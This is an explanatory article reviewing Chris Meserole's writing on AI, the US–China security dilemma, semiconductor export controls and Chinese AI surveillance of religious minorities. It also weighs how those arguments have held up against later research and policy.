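# Chris Meserole's Brookings and Lawfare writing on AI, national security and US–China competition

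## Who is Chris Meserole, and what did he write about AI and China?

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who works on the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He spent eight years at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and left in autumn 2023 to become the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a non-profit, supported by leading AI companies, that develops and shares safety and security practices for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023.

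While at Brookings, Meserole wrote and spoke about AI in the US–China rivalry, the Chinese government's use of AI to watch its own population, and what the US government should do. He produced only seven pieces in five years, including two with co-authors and one panel discussion. They are of interest in large part because he now runs the body through which the leading AI companies cooperate on safety.

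### From extremism to AI

Meserole studied religion and political violence before he turned to AI. A CV published by Brookings lists a Harvard degree from 2002, two divinity degrees from Yale, and a 2017 doctorate from the University of Maryland. The doctorate was in comparative politics and political methodology, according to the RESOLVE Network, a research group on violent extremism. Political methodology and machine learning are both largely applied statistics, which helps explain why he could write about how AI works as well as its politics.

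Meserole joined Brookings as a pre-doctoral fellow in 2015 and became a fellow in its Foreign Policy program in 2017. His 2018 essays on AI still list his affiliation as the Center for Middle East Policy. He was deputy director of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from 2019, its director of research and policy from 2020, and its director by July 2023. The four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum announced his appointment on October 25, 2023, in a joint statement that OpenAI also published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

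Meserole worked on terrorism throughout his time at Brookings. In 2019 he and Daniel Byman, a Brookings colleague, published one piece on how technology companies should use official lists of terrorist groups and another on how they could fight white supremacist violence. He also co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and extremism for an industry counterterrorism forum, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*. This work led him to China because governments buy much the same equipment to find dissidents as to find militants. His RESOLVE Network biography lists among his interests the use of AI by authoritarian regimes "often under the pretext of 'countering extremism'".

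The connection is plainest in *Wars of None*, a review essay from July 2018 (Meserole 2018). In it, Meserole took up an argument by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro that insurgencies are contests over information. Rebels hide among civilians, so a government cannot defeat them until somebody tells it who and where they are. Mobile phones help the government because informants can call a tip line cheaply and anonymously. Meserole then asked what happens when cameras with facial recognition replace the tip line. A state with enough sensors and computing power would no longer need informants, and could bypass civilians without winning them over or terrorizing them. He called this the "big brother" approach, and his two early examples were Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang and an "electronic" border wall that an American startup was building in Texas.

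He did not think the state was bound to win, because insurgents might build drones nearly as good as an army's if AI stayed cheap and openly available. He guessed that insurgents would do better in weak states but have less room to operate almost everywhere else.

### The mood in 2017 and 2018

In March 2016 a Google program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, before an audience of more than 280 million people, most of them Chinese. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* credits the match with setting off an AI craze in China. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its "New Generation AI Development Plan", which called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI by 2030. Official Chinese rhetoric also promoted "military-civil fusion", the pooling of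 civilian and military technology, to erode America's edge.

Americans were not used to a rival announcing a timetable for overtaking them. Washington tightened its screening of foreign investment, scrutinized Chinese academic exchanges more closely, imposed tariffs and prosecuted more cases of economic espionage. Talk of an arms race was already common. Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) said that advances in AI were provoking fear and "often hyperbole", and quoted a tweet in which Elon Musk named competition for AI superiority as the most likely cause of a third world war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz was more measured. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argued that it was critical to work out how AI could matter for national security, whether its effects proved revolutionary or only incremental.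 Meserole later named Horowitz as one of the few scholars who had looked beyond autonomous weapons to broader foreign policy questions.

Meserole gave his own account of this turn five years later, in the 2023 Brookings webinar *The geopolitics of generative AI*. He said American policy towards China's technology sector had rested on two assumptions since the early 1980s. One was that a China grown rich on high technology would want to uphold the international order. The other was complacency, as hardly anyone expected China to get close to the leading edge. Both failed under Xi Jinping, the second because Chinese translation and computer vision models began to beat the best American and European ones.

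His dates are slightly inconsistent. He put the collapse within two or three years of Xi's coming to power, which would be about 2015, but placed the Chinese models "five or six years" before the webinar, which would be 2017 or 2018. The later date better matches the alarm in Washington. Not everyone at Brookings shared that alarm. The Brookings report on US-China relations called China's plan to dominate AI "more ambition than achievement to date" and warned that separating the two countries' technology sectors would hurt American firms.

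### The seven pieces

In order of publication, they are:

- July 1, 2018, in Lawfare, a website on national security law and policy. Meserole reviewed two books on modern war and asked whether AI would favor insurgents or governments.
- October 2018, for Brookings. In *What is Machine Learning?*, Meserole explained to policymakers how the technology works and where it fails.
- November 4, 2018, in Lawfare. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that uncertainty about AI could push the United States and China into arming against each other although neither wants war.
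- August 2019, for Brookings. Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, compared the ways in which China and Russia use digital technology to control people at home and gain influence abroad.
- July 22, 2020, before the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body. Meserole, in *Technological surveillance of religion in China*, testified on how Chinese authorities track Muslims, Tibetan Buddhists and Christians.
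- September 2022, for Brookings. Brandt, Kreps and colleagues (2022), in *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, proposed a strategy covering talent, technical standards, research, and trade and industrial policy. The five authors were Jessica Brandt, Sarah Kreps, Meserole, Pavneet Singh and Melanie Sisson.
- July 19, 2023, at Brookings. In the webinar on generative AI, Meserole discussed chip restrictions and where they might lead, alongside Samm Sacks of Yale and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, with Brandt as moderator.

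Meserole wrote the two Lawfare essays, the explainer and the testimony alone. He answered questions live in the webinar, so a loose phrase there deserves less weight than a sentence in a prepared text. The two co-written briefs are weaker evidence of his own views, especially the 2022 brief, whose recommendations range from visas for skilled workers to a strategic reserve of chips.

### How he explained the technology

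The explainer doesn't discuss China, but the other pieces rely on its account of what AI is. Machine learning is a way of building software that finds statistical patterns in examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by a person. Meserole's central claim was that much of what people call intelligence consists of estimating probabilities. Someone who recognizes a face, for example, is unconsciously estimating how likely it is that they have seen it before.

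The dominant tool is the deep neural network, which splits such an estimate into many small steps arranged in layers. Meserole, who had just written about cameras and insurgents, used the example of a program that detects faces. Units in the first layer might respond to simple lines and curves. The next layer combines these into corners and circles, a third detects a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye, and the last detects two eyes and a nose. The program uses that last layer to calculate how likely the picture is to contain a face. A researcher supplies the pictures and chooses the number of layers and units, but doesn't specify what each unit should detect. The program instead learns this by guessing, checking how well the guess worked, and adjusting, many times over.

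He acknowledged that a network reproduces the biases in its training data and struggles with cases the data did not contain. A few stickers can stop it from recognizing a stop sign. He also thought language systems of this kind would probably improve only up to a point, because they learn that "king" and "queen" are statistically related without understanding either word.

That forecast has not held up well. Deep neural networks trained on text have since done much that he doubted they could, and by the 2023 webinar Meserole was discussing how Washington might keep China from getting models with advanced reasoning abilities. He had hedged, though, calling it "very unclear" whether statistics could reproduce all of human intelligence and telling policymakers that existing systems would keep them busy enough.

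He also claimed, without qualification, that no AI would ever settle whether American foreign policy should put security or economic development first, because a person has to define what counts as success. Models now produce fluent answers to such questions on request. But whether anyone should treat those answers as settled is still a political matter, and on that narrower point his argument seems to hold up.

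A month later, in the November 2018 essay, Meserole described AI as "a function of algorithms, data, and computing power". Algorithms are the procedures by which a program learns, data are the examples it learns from, and computing power comes from the chips that do the arithmetic. He wrote that all three had been improving at a steady exponential rate, so one could forecast AI fairly well over a short period, but a breakthrough in any of them could make a longer forecast wrong. He cited algorithms that learn from a single example and exotic hardware such as quantum computers as possible breakthroughs.

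In 2023 he stressed a different development, the transformer, a network design published in 2017, before he wrote the essay. In the webinar he said that Chinese developers had invested less in it, partly because its output is harder for its makers to control, and that they had fallen perhaps two or three years behind.

### Dual use, export controls and Track II

AI is one of many dual-use technologies, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Meserole emphasized that commercial firms develop AI, whereas armed forces had developed most earlier military technologies themselves. These firms depend on a supply chain that crosses many borders, including China's, so a government cannot isolate military AI without disrupting civilian AI.

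In the Brookings webinar, Meserole used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold, to show why restricting American investment in Chinese military AI is hard. He ranked AlphaFold among the most important positive breakthroughs of the previous five years, but engineers could fairly easily adapt its underlying design for military systems. An official would have to write a rule that blocked funding for the military use without also blocking it for the protein research. Startups also change direction after they have taken investment. Meserole said he sympathized with whoever had to draft such a rule.

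At a July 2020 USCIRF hearing, Meserole recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stop selling China lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips with light. Government limits on selling particular goods, software or know-how abroad are called export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on dual-use technology. The hearing's witness list, *Technological Surveillance of Religion in China*, puts the bureau's acting head, Cordell Hull, on the first panel and Meserole on the second.

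Such controls can restrict computing power more easily than his other two inputs, algorithms and data. Algorithms circulate in published papers and data is easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical goods, and very few companies can make the equipment needed to produce them. Meserole called semiconductors "the low-hanging fruit" in 2023. The Brookings report on US-China relations recommended choosing a few key technologies and guarding them fiercely, an approach that former defense secretary Robert Gates had called a "small yard, high fence." It is hard to decide how much to restrict when the technology is as general as machine learning.

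Track II dialogues are talks between experts from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. The participants cannot make binding commitments, which limits what they can achieve but lets them speak more freely. The same report suggested that Washington and Beijing might have to start at this level on some subjects, such as interference in each other's politics, and move to official channels later. During the webinar, Sacks described a similar meeting at a conference in a neutral country, with no officials at the table. She and Chinese scholars had talked about raising children in the age of AI, and she said she saw little room for such conversations in the political climate of the day. While at Brookings, Meserole had organized a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. It concentrated on AI safety and on test and evaluation, which means checking what an AI system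 can do, and how it fails, before and during use.

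## Why did he think AI would deepen US–China distrust, and what was his remedy?

Meserole gave his fullest account of the rivalry in his November 2018 Lawfare essay. He started from an old theory of why states go to war without wanting to, and ended with a proposal about computer hardware. Several governments later took similar steps, though mostly on different hardware.

### The security dilemma

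In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, so both arm although neither wants war. Meserole dated the idea to 1949 and named no theorist, but he quoted the phrase "irreducible dilemma", which comes from the British historian Herbert Butterfield. Butterfield's explanation was psychological. A government knows it means no harm, so it can't see why its neighbor is nervous, and it mistakes the neighbor's precautions for hostility. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 and put more weight on the lack of any authority above states. Each state has to protect itself, and the power it gathers to do so gives the others a reason to gather more.

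In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defense. AI makes that distinction harder to draw, because software that tracks an incoming missile can also help to aim one.

A small game, of a kind Jervis used, shows how doubt alone can start a build-up. The numbers are an illustration and not Meserole's. Two states each choose between restraint and arming, and each gets these scores:

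| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. But if one of them thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, restraint earns it 4(1 − *p*) on average, and arming earns 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint is at least as good only while *p* is one third or less. At 30 percent, restraint averages 2.8 and arming 2.7. At 40 percent, restraint averages 2.4 and arming 2.6, so the state arms. Its rival sees this and arms too, and they end up with 2 each instead of 4, even though neither state's preferences have changed.

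### Two kinds of uncertainty

Meserole argued that new military technology has always made the dilemma worse, because states don't know how a rival will use it or how powerful it will become. He illustrated uncertainty about use with the 1930s, when the major powers knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but nobody knew how these technologies would perform in battle until the German blitzkrieg through Poland and France. His example of uncertainty about power was the early Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each feared that the other would develop stronger nuclear missiles, and an arms race followed.

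Meserole thought AI created uncertainty both about how a rival would use it and about how powerful it would become. Militaries can build it into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, so a rival could use it in many ways. In 2018 nobody could say how swarms of unmanned submarines would change naval warfare, or which military would be best at absorbing the technology. Meserole thought the answers were partly beside the point, because strategists who have to ask such questions are already worried. He thought it was even less certain how powerful AI would become. A rival might surprise everyone with ordinary AI, as Germany had with ordinary tanks, or it might build much better AI and gain a military advantage that nobody could overcome.

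That last fear matters a good deal in the game, because the 0 in the table is too high if being the only one to show restraint could mean permanent inferiority. If it is −4 instead, restraint makes sense only while the chance that the rival arms is one in seven or less, so a state that dreads falling behind needs much less suspicion to start arming.

One good reason to doubt this picture is that the game assumes both sides prefer mutual restraint. A state that would score 5 by arming alone does best to arm whatever its rival does, so reassurance won't help. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in the 1990s that theorists of the security dilemma had overlooked states of this kind, which want to overturn the existing order and not just to feel safe. The 2018 essay doesn't say whether China is one of them. By 2023 Meserole had concluded that a richer China was not going to uphold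 the international order, which makes it harder to assume that China prefers mutual restraint.

The other doubt is whether AI could give a country an unbeatable edge. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, examined what happens if states race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not free either side from the threat of nuclear retaliation. No government could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. So even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replied in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival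 is about to escape retaliation may attack early, even if it is wrong about the technology.

### Three options and a dividing line

Meserole's remedy for uncertainty about use was fairly modest. Militaries could hold war games and test their own plans against people playing the enemy. They could also show new capabilities in public, as the Chinese navy did when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones that June.

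Uncertainty about power was harder to reduce because companies, not armies, were developing AI, and their supply chains crossed borders. Meserole saw three ways for the two countries to manage this:

- **Full cooperation.** They would trade freely in commercial AI and set up joint bodies to monitor military uses. This would reduce uncertainty, but each country would depend more on the other's technology. He called it a non-starter because they were too suspicious of each other.
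- **Full competition.** They would impose strict export controls on AI hardware and software and build up their own industries. He thought neither could afford to take the supply chain apart, especially in the short run.
- **A mix.** They would control only selected hardware and software, and open official channels to share information about the technologies affected.

He objected to full competition partly because it would leave each side knowing less about the other. When companies sell AI openly, a foreign government can buy and test it to get a fair idea of what the other country can do. If trade stops, it has to guess, and the game above illustrates the risk of guessing.

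He settled on the mix as the "least worst option", though he worried that governments would choose what to restrict case by case. To avoid that, he suggested that the two countries could trade fairly freely in AI applications while strictly limiting exports of the hardware needed to produce them. His examples of such hardware were neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's nerve cells, and quantum computers.

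There is some logic to the line, though he did not spell it out. Applications show what a country can do now, and hardware affects what it can do later, so his rule would keep information flowing while slowing the spread of future power. But the same advanced chip can both train a model and run it. A government that restricts chips to slow the production of AI therefore also makes AI harder to use, and Meserole did not want to restrict its use.

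### Would more openness calm a rival?

Displays of new weapons look to me like the weakest part of the remedy.

A rival can learn something about how a state might fight from a parade of 50 drones, but the parade also proves that the state is arming, which raises *p* in the game. And a state planning a surprise has no reason to advertise it; Germany, for example, did not publicly demonstrate the blitzkrieg.

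Sarah Kreps, who wrote the 2022 Brookings brief with Meserole and others, is closer to Meserole on this. In her RAND essay, she agreed that uncertainty does more than capability to cause miscalculation, but she drew a different conclusion. She argued that the dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives, so a faster race in which governments can watch each other's progress might be safer than a slow, secret one. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Her argument also depends on AGI's arrival being recognizable, and it may not be. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast discussion, the technology policy scholar R. David Edelman said one could argue that a form of AGI already existed, and that no memo would announce it.

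Kreps conceded that openness is risky for whoever goes first. A government can copy code, hide it, or disclose only the parts it wants seen, and China might decide that secrecy was worth more than openness. She suggested watching things that are harder to hide, such as the computing power and energy that developers use.

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe were more pessimistic about checking what a rival has, arguing that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. But to check an AI model, they might need its algorithms and training data, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. This is a serious problem for the joint monitoring bodies in Meserole's cooperative option, and a lesser one for the information channels in his mixed option.

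Vaynman and Volpe suggested that leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognize, for example by running it on separate hardware. They pointed out that long-range missiles and space rockets at first looked much alike. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets stood in the open, because officials made different choices about each. But the scheme would work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage, and Meserole thought nobody could know whether that was true of AI.

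### Is it a race?

Edelman and Kyle Chan, a Brookings expert on Chinese technology, both thought "race" was too simple a word. Chan said American labs were pursuing AGI, while China mainly wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. He expected the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced models and China to move faster in robots and self-driving vehicles. Edelman thought American officials used the idea of a race largely to justify policies they already favored, but that the idea had deeper political roots in China.

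This is a useful correction to talk of a single winner, but it doesn't remove the security dilemma, because two states can frighten each other even if they want different things. Chan himself worried about what would happen if China were first to get a model with very strong hacking abilities. Edelman described a danger that the 2018 essay left out, in which a military system that uses some AI shoots down a plane, nobody can explain why, and leaders have very little time to talk before they must respond.

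The discussion also supports Meserole's point about markets. Chan said many American developers liked Chinese models, which are cheap and free to download, and many Chinese developers liked Anthropic's Claude. Engineers in each country therefore learned a lot about the other's technology, regardless of what their governments wanted.

### From quantum computers to lithography machines

Meserole's hardware proposal became more concrete over the next two years. In the 2019 brief, he and Alina Polyakova pointed to China's weakness in chipmaking. In July 2020, Meserole proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly block sales of lithography machines, which Chinese companies had yet to show they could design and build at the level needed to print state-of-the-art chips. His reason this time was Chinese surveillance rather than the balance of military power.

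Khan and Flynn (2020) had taken a similar view three months earlier in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which explained that companies from three countries held over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government had already let ASML's license to export one to China lapse in 2019, under American pressure. Meserole's call for a broader block therefore mattered mostly for older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

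The large change came on October 7, 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* counts 11 types of equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. The United States acted before its allies, partly because Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could, and partly to prove that it would accept losses before asking others to. It still needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, as Meserole had said it would.

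Japan and the Netherlands each introduced their own controls in 2023. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Japan required licenses for 23 types of technology and the Netherlands for a small number of products. Neither country's controls named China.

Meserole was right that hardware would be important but mostly wrong about which hardware. The 2022 export controls covered conventional AI chips, descendants of the graphics processors he had described as the current technology. He had expected the next leap to come from exotic machines. Instead, as Miles Brundage explained in the RAND collection, developers made great progress by training large neural networks with far more data and ordinary computing power. Washington did add controls on quantum computers in 2024, in rules that ST&R's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* summarizes.

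In January 2026 the American government loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licenses for chips as good as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review applications case by case. An exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers. President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

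Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third fiscal quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had stopped shipping them by November. This is roughly the case-by-case policymaking Meserole had warned about.

Members of Congress want to go further on lithography. Their MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would extend to immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of older machine. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that his government opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders. Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), published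 in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Bloomberg and Reuters in reporting that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. Meserole had imagined allies acting together, but this bill would punish them if they refused.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence in favor is that Chinese developers are short of computing power. Chan said the controls were slowing them down and making it harder to train models on the American scale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares these controls with those of the Cold War, cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips at Chinese factories.

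Critics reply that China is learning to do without foreign suppliers, and Chan agreed with them too. He said China was trying to reproduce almost the entire global chip industry at home, which he believed no country had attempted before. Its companies were also linking large numbers of weaker chips together and designing models that need less computing power. He doubted that Huawei's individual chips would ever match Nvidia's, but thought that China might make chips good enough for running AI on a large scale. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in saying so, because it expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China.

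Supporters of tighter controls blame loopholes for the same Chinese progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues that large gaps in the equipment rules made much of it possible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted to bring in Germany, which controls key optical systems, and South Korea, which controls high-bandwidth memory. It also wanted allied companies to stop maintaining immersion DUV machines already in China. There is now some dispute over whether even the ban on EUV machines has held. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the US commerce secretary told ASML in June 2026 that one might be operating there, which the company denied.

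The case that the controls have bought time seems fairly strong, since even Chan, who stresses their drawbacks, accepts it. It is much harder to say how much of China's drive for self-reliance they caused. That drive began before 2022. Khan and Flynn described China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, as already relying on extensive state subsidies in 2020. But Edelman asked whether Xi Jinping could have won enough support at home for such an expensive effort without American restrictions, and said we may never know.

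The results are mixed at best by Meserole's own standard. He rejected full competition because he thought neither country could afford to separate its supply chain from the other's, and China is now spending heavily to do much of that. He also wanted controls to come with official channels for sharing information about the restricted technologies. In August 2023, ten months after the first big round of controls, the American and Chinese commerce departments agreed to exchange information about how they enforce export controls. That might clear up misunderstandings about the rules, but neither side would learn much from it about how powerful the other's AI was becoming.

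## What did he say about China's AI surveillance, and has it held up?

### Doing without informants

In *Wars of None*, Meserole argued that mass surveillance could replace the informants a government normally needs to find insurgents. As evidence that information matters so much, he cited the book by Berman, Felter and Shapiro, who compared the spread of phone networks in Iraq with the pattern of attacks. Phones seemed to reduce insurgent violence, even though insurgents could use them to coordinate. The Taliban and Boko Haram attacked phone towers, which suggests they had reached the same conclusion.

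Meserole described two possible futures. If AI stays cheap, rebels could add object-recognition software to store-bought drones like those the Islamic State flew in Iraq and Syria, which might shift the balance slightly in their favor. But if AI works best at scale and under central control, a government with access to American or Chinese systems could unravel insurgent networks quickly. In this second scenario, which he called "wars of none", the government might know so much that it would seldom need violence.

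### Cameras at home, sales abroad

A year later, in a 2019 brief with Alina Polyakova, he described something close to the second future as already under way in China. The brief was about digital authoritarianism, which is authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad.

Polyakova and Meserole traced the Chinese system to SkyNet, a national camera network that two ministries launched in 2005. Beijing had 800,000 cameras by 2010, and in 2015 its police boasted that the cameras covered the whole city. That year the government set a goal of covering all public spaces and leading industries by 2020. The resulting program, Sharp Eyes, was meant to link smartphones and smart TVs to the cameras. Polyakova and Meserole thought the goal was far-fetched but the program's reach was extraordinary.

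Nobody could watch that many screens, so the plan depended on AI. SenseTime, a Chinese startup, wanted to build a system that could follow individuals across 100,000 high-resolution video feeds at once. SenseTime and two other startups, Yitu and Megvii, received over $2 billion in government-initiated investment in 2018. In an early success, facial recognition picked out a suspected fugitive in a crowd of 60,000 at a concert in Jiangxi province, and police arrested him within minutes.

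The brief's claims about "social credit" were more careful. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a plan to rate every citizen's trustworthiness by 2020, and many foreigners assumed it had already done so. Polyakova and Meserole called a national score "still more an aspiration than a reality". They were right to be cautious, as the deadline passed without one. But officials did use blacklists to keep millions of people off planes and trains.

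In its best-known figures, which concern exports, the brief reported that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems and that at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led training on "new media" or "information management". Both counts come from Shahbaz (2018), *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, a report for Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom. Shahbaz examined only 65 countries, so 18 is a minimum. The figure of 36 counts countries whose representatives, some of them journalists, attended training, so "36 governments" is a little too strong.

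The brief contrasted this with a cheaper Russian model, which relied on repressive laws and pressure on internet companies at home, and on disinformation abroad. It suggested that poorer governments might find the Russian approach easier to copy.

### From Tibet to Xinjiang

In July 2020, Meserole testified about how AI surveillance affects religious believers. He argued that the Communist Party had long been able to suppress public worship but had struggled to see what people did in private until it could monitor them through cameras and phones.

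Officials no longer had to close a mosque or church to control it, because cameras inside let them single out individual worshippers. They did shut one popular Beijing church after it refused to install cameras. Surveillance also exposed groups that met in secret. In Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghur Muslims live, phone locations, vehicle data and checkpoint logs could show that members of the same religious network were meeting.

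The authorities could also look for signs of religious identity. Software that Chinese companies had trained on pictures of minorities alerted police when it classified someone on camera as a Uyghur Muslim or Tibetan Buddhist. Sharp Eyes could let the authorities see customary practices inside the home. To learn what people believed, officials read messages on WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, and made people install software that logged what was on their phones. They detained some people just for texting verses of the Quran.

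Meserole warned that the software for classifying minorities was probably inaccurate. Ordinary facial recognition compares a face with a stored photograph, but this software has to guess ethnicity from appearance. Even so, China's police ministry called for Uyghur detection in guidelines from December 2017, and police appear to have requested more advanced versions in at least 12 projects by 2019, according to Peterson and Hoffman's *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (2022).

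He traced many of the methods to one official, Chen Quanguo. As party secretary in Tibet, Chen began an "iron grid" campaign in 2011. It divided towns into cells, each with a police unit that could see the cell's video and communications feeds. Reported protests and self-immolations fell, but the campaign badly damaged Tibetan Buddhist life. In Xinjiang, riots had left more than 150 people dead in 2009, and militants from the region carried out several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014. Chen moved there in 2016 and built another grid. By then, deep learning had made real-time facial recognition more feasible.

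Xinjiang's version reached much further. The authorities put cameras on buses, satellite trackers in vehicles and monitoring software on phones, and took DNA samples at checkpoints. In 2017 Chen commissioned a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to analyze the data. The laws against "extremism" were often deliberately vague, so officials could usually find something in the data to justify detaining a person. Meserole cited an estimate that 10 percent of Uyghurs had passed through detention camps, and he described forced labor, rape and forced sterilization there.

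In the most hopeful part of the 2018 essay, Meserole suggested that a government with an overwhelming advantage in information might need less violence. Xinjiang, his leading Chinese example of that advantage, counts against the idea, because the government there combined surveillance with mass detention.

### Who drives the exports?

The 2019 brief said that Beijing had pushed surveillance technology abroad to gain strategic leverage as well as revenue. In *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), Weiss objected that local politics mattered more than Chinese strategy. She thought Beijing wanted a world in which autocracies could survive but was not trying to make other countries into copies of China. She also doubted that the training sessions taught much, citing Maria Repnikova's finding that they were mainly meant to show off China's success.

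Weiss also pointed out that companies in democracies sell these tools. Saudi Arabia buys them from American, British and Japanese companies as well as Huawei. Peterson and Hoffman note that Libyan agents under Muammar Gaddafi spied on journalists with French technology, and that Bahrain probably used a German company's products to intercept activists' messages. The 2019 brief had already partly addressed this point by proposing sanctions on American and European suppliers too.

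The best numbers come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 surveillance-AI deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies and American companies to 57, so the brief's figure of 18 was far below the eventual total.

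To find out whether China favored autocracies, the economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic equipment, because China might sell more of everything to such countries. They found that being an autocracy or weak democracy raised a country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI by about 22 percentage points relative to those other technologies, though the estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence range of about 2 to 42 points. They found no such pattern in American sales.

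When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the chance of its buying surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The pattern did not hold for American surveillance AI, China's other advanced exports, or mature democracies. Governments seem to buy when they fear their own people, which supports Weiss. But they turn to China in particular, which supports the brief's description of it as the "supplier of choice" for illiberal regimes.

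One reason may be that Chinese police contracts give companies large amounts of street video to train their software on. In earlier work, the same economists found that companies became more likely to export after winning such contracts. The economists could not test whether Beijing also subsidizes sales to autocracies for political reasons.

It is harder to show that the technology keeps autocrats in power. Only 1 of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI than average during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others, a difference of four countries. As Weiss had warned, governments that buy such tools may differ from the rest to begin with. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline of fair elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. They also found signs of a similar decline where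 such governments bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate was less certain.

The data may also be missing sales to autocrats that American companies kept quiet about. The economists repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, and got very similar results.

Critics also disagree with the brief about price. Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, reads it as concluding that most governments could not afford China's model on a large scale. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have found the money, helped by free trials, subsidies and Chinese state loans. Ecuador paid in oil. The correction is fair, although the brief had hedged its conclusion and also predicted growing demand for Chinese systems.

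Laws are still cheaper than surveillance equipment. *Innovators and Emulators* (Andrzejewski, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2023) examines online censorship in five countries under Chinese and Russian influence. One expert interviewed for the study described a recent Nicaraguan law as "basically [a] copy-paste from Russia". Nicaragua's government seldom used technology to censor, mostly because it lacked the skills. Uganda's government also lacked the skills, but Huawei helped it get into opposition politicians' communications. A government can therefore copy Russian laws and also buy Chinese equipment, so the brief's contrast between the Chinese and Russian models looks too sharp.

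### How well does it work?

Meserole claimed that a state with enough sensors would have "little need for informants". Years later, China still relies on them. The political scientist Minxin Pei puts their number at 16 million, or about one for every 90 people, according to WBUR (2024). Pei writes in the China Leadership Monitor that the surveillance system depends mainly on labor and organization. Local officials and informants still have to check where people on police watch lists are.

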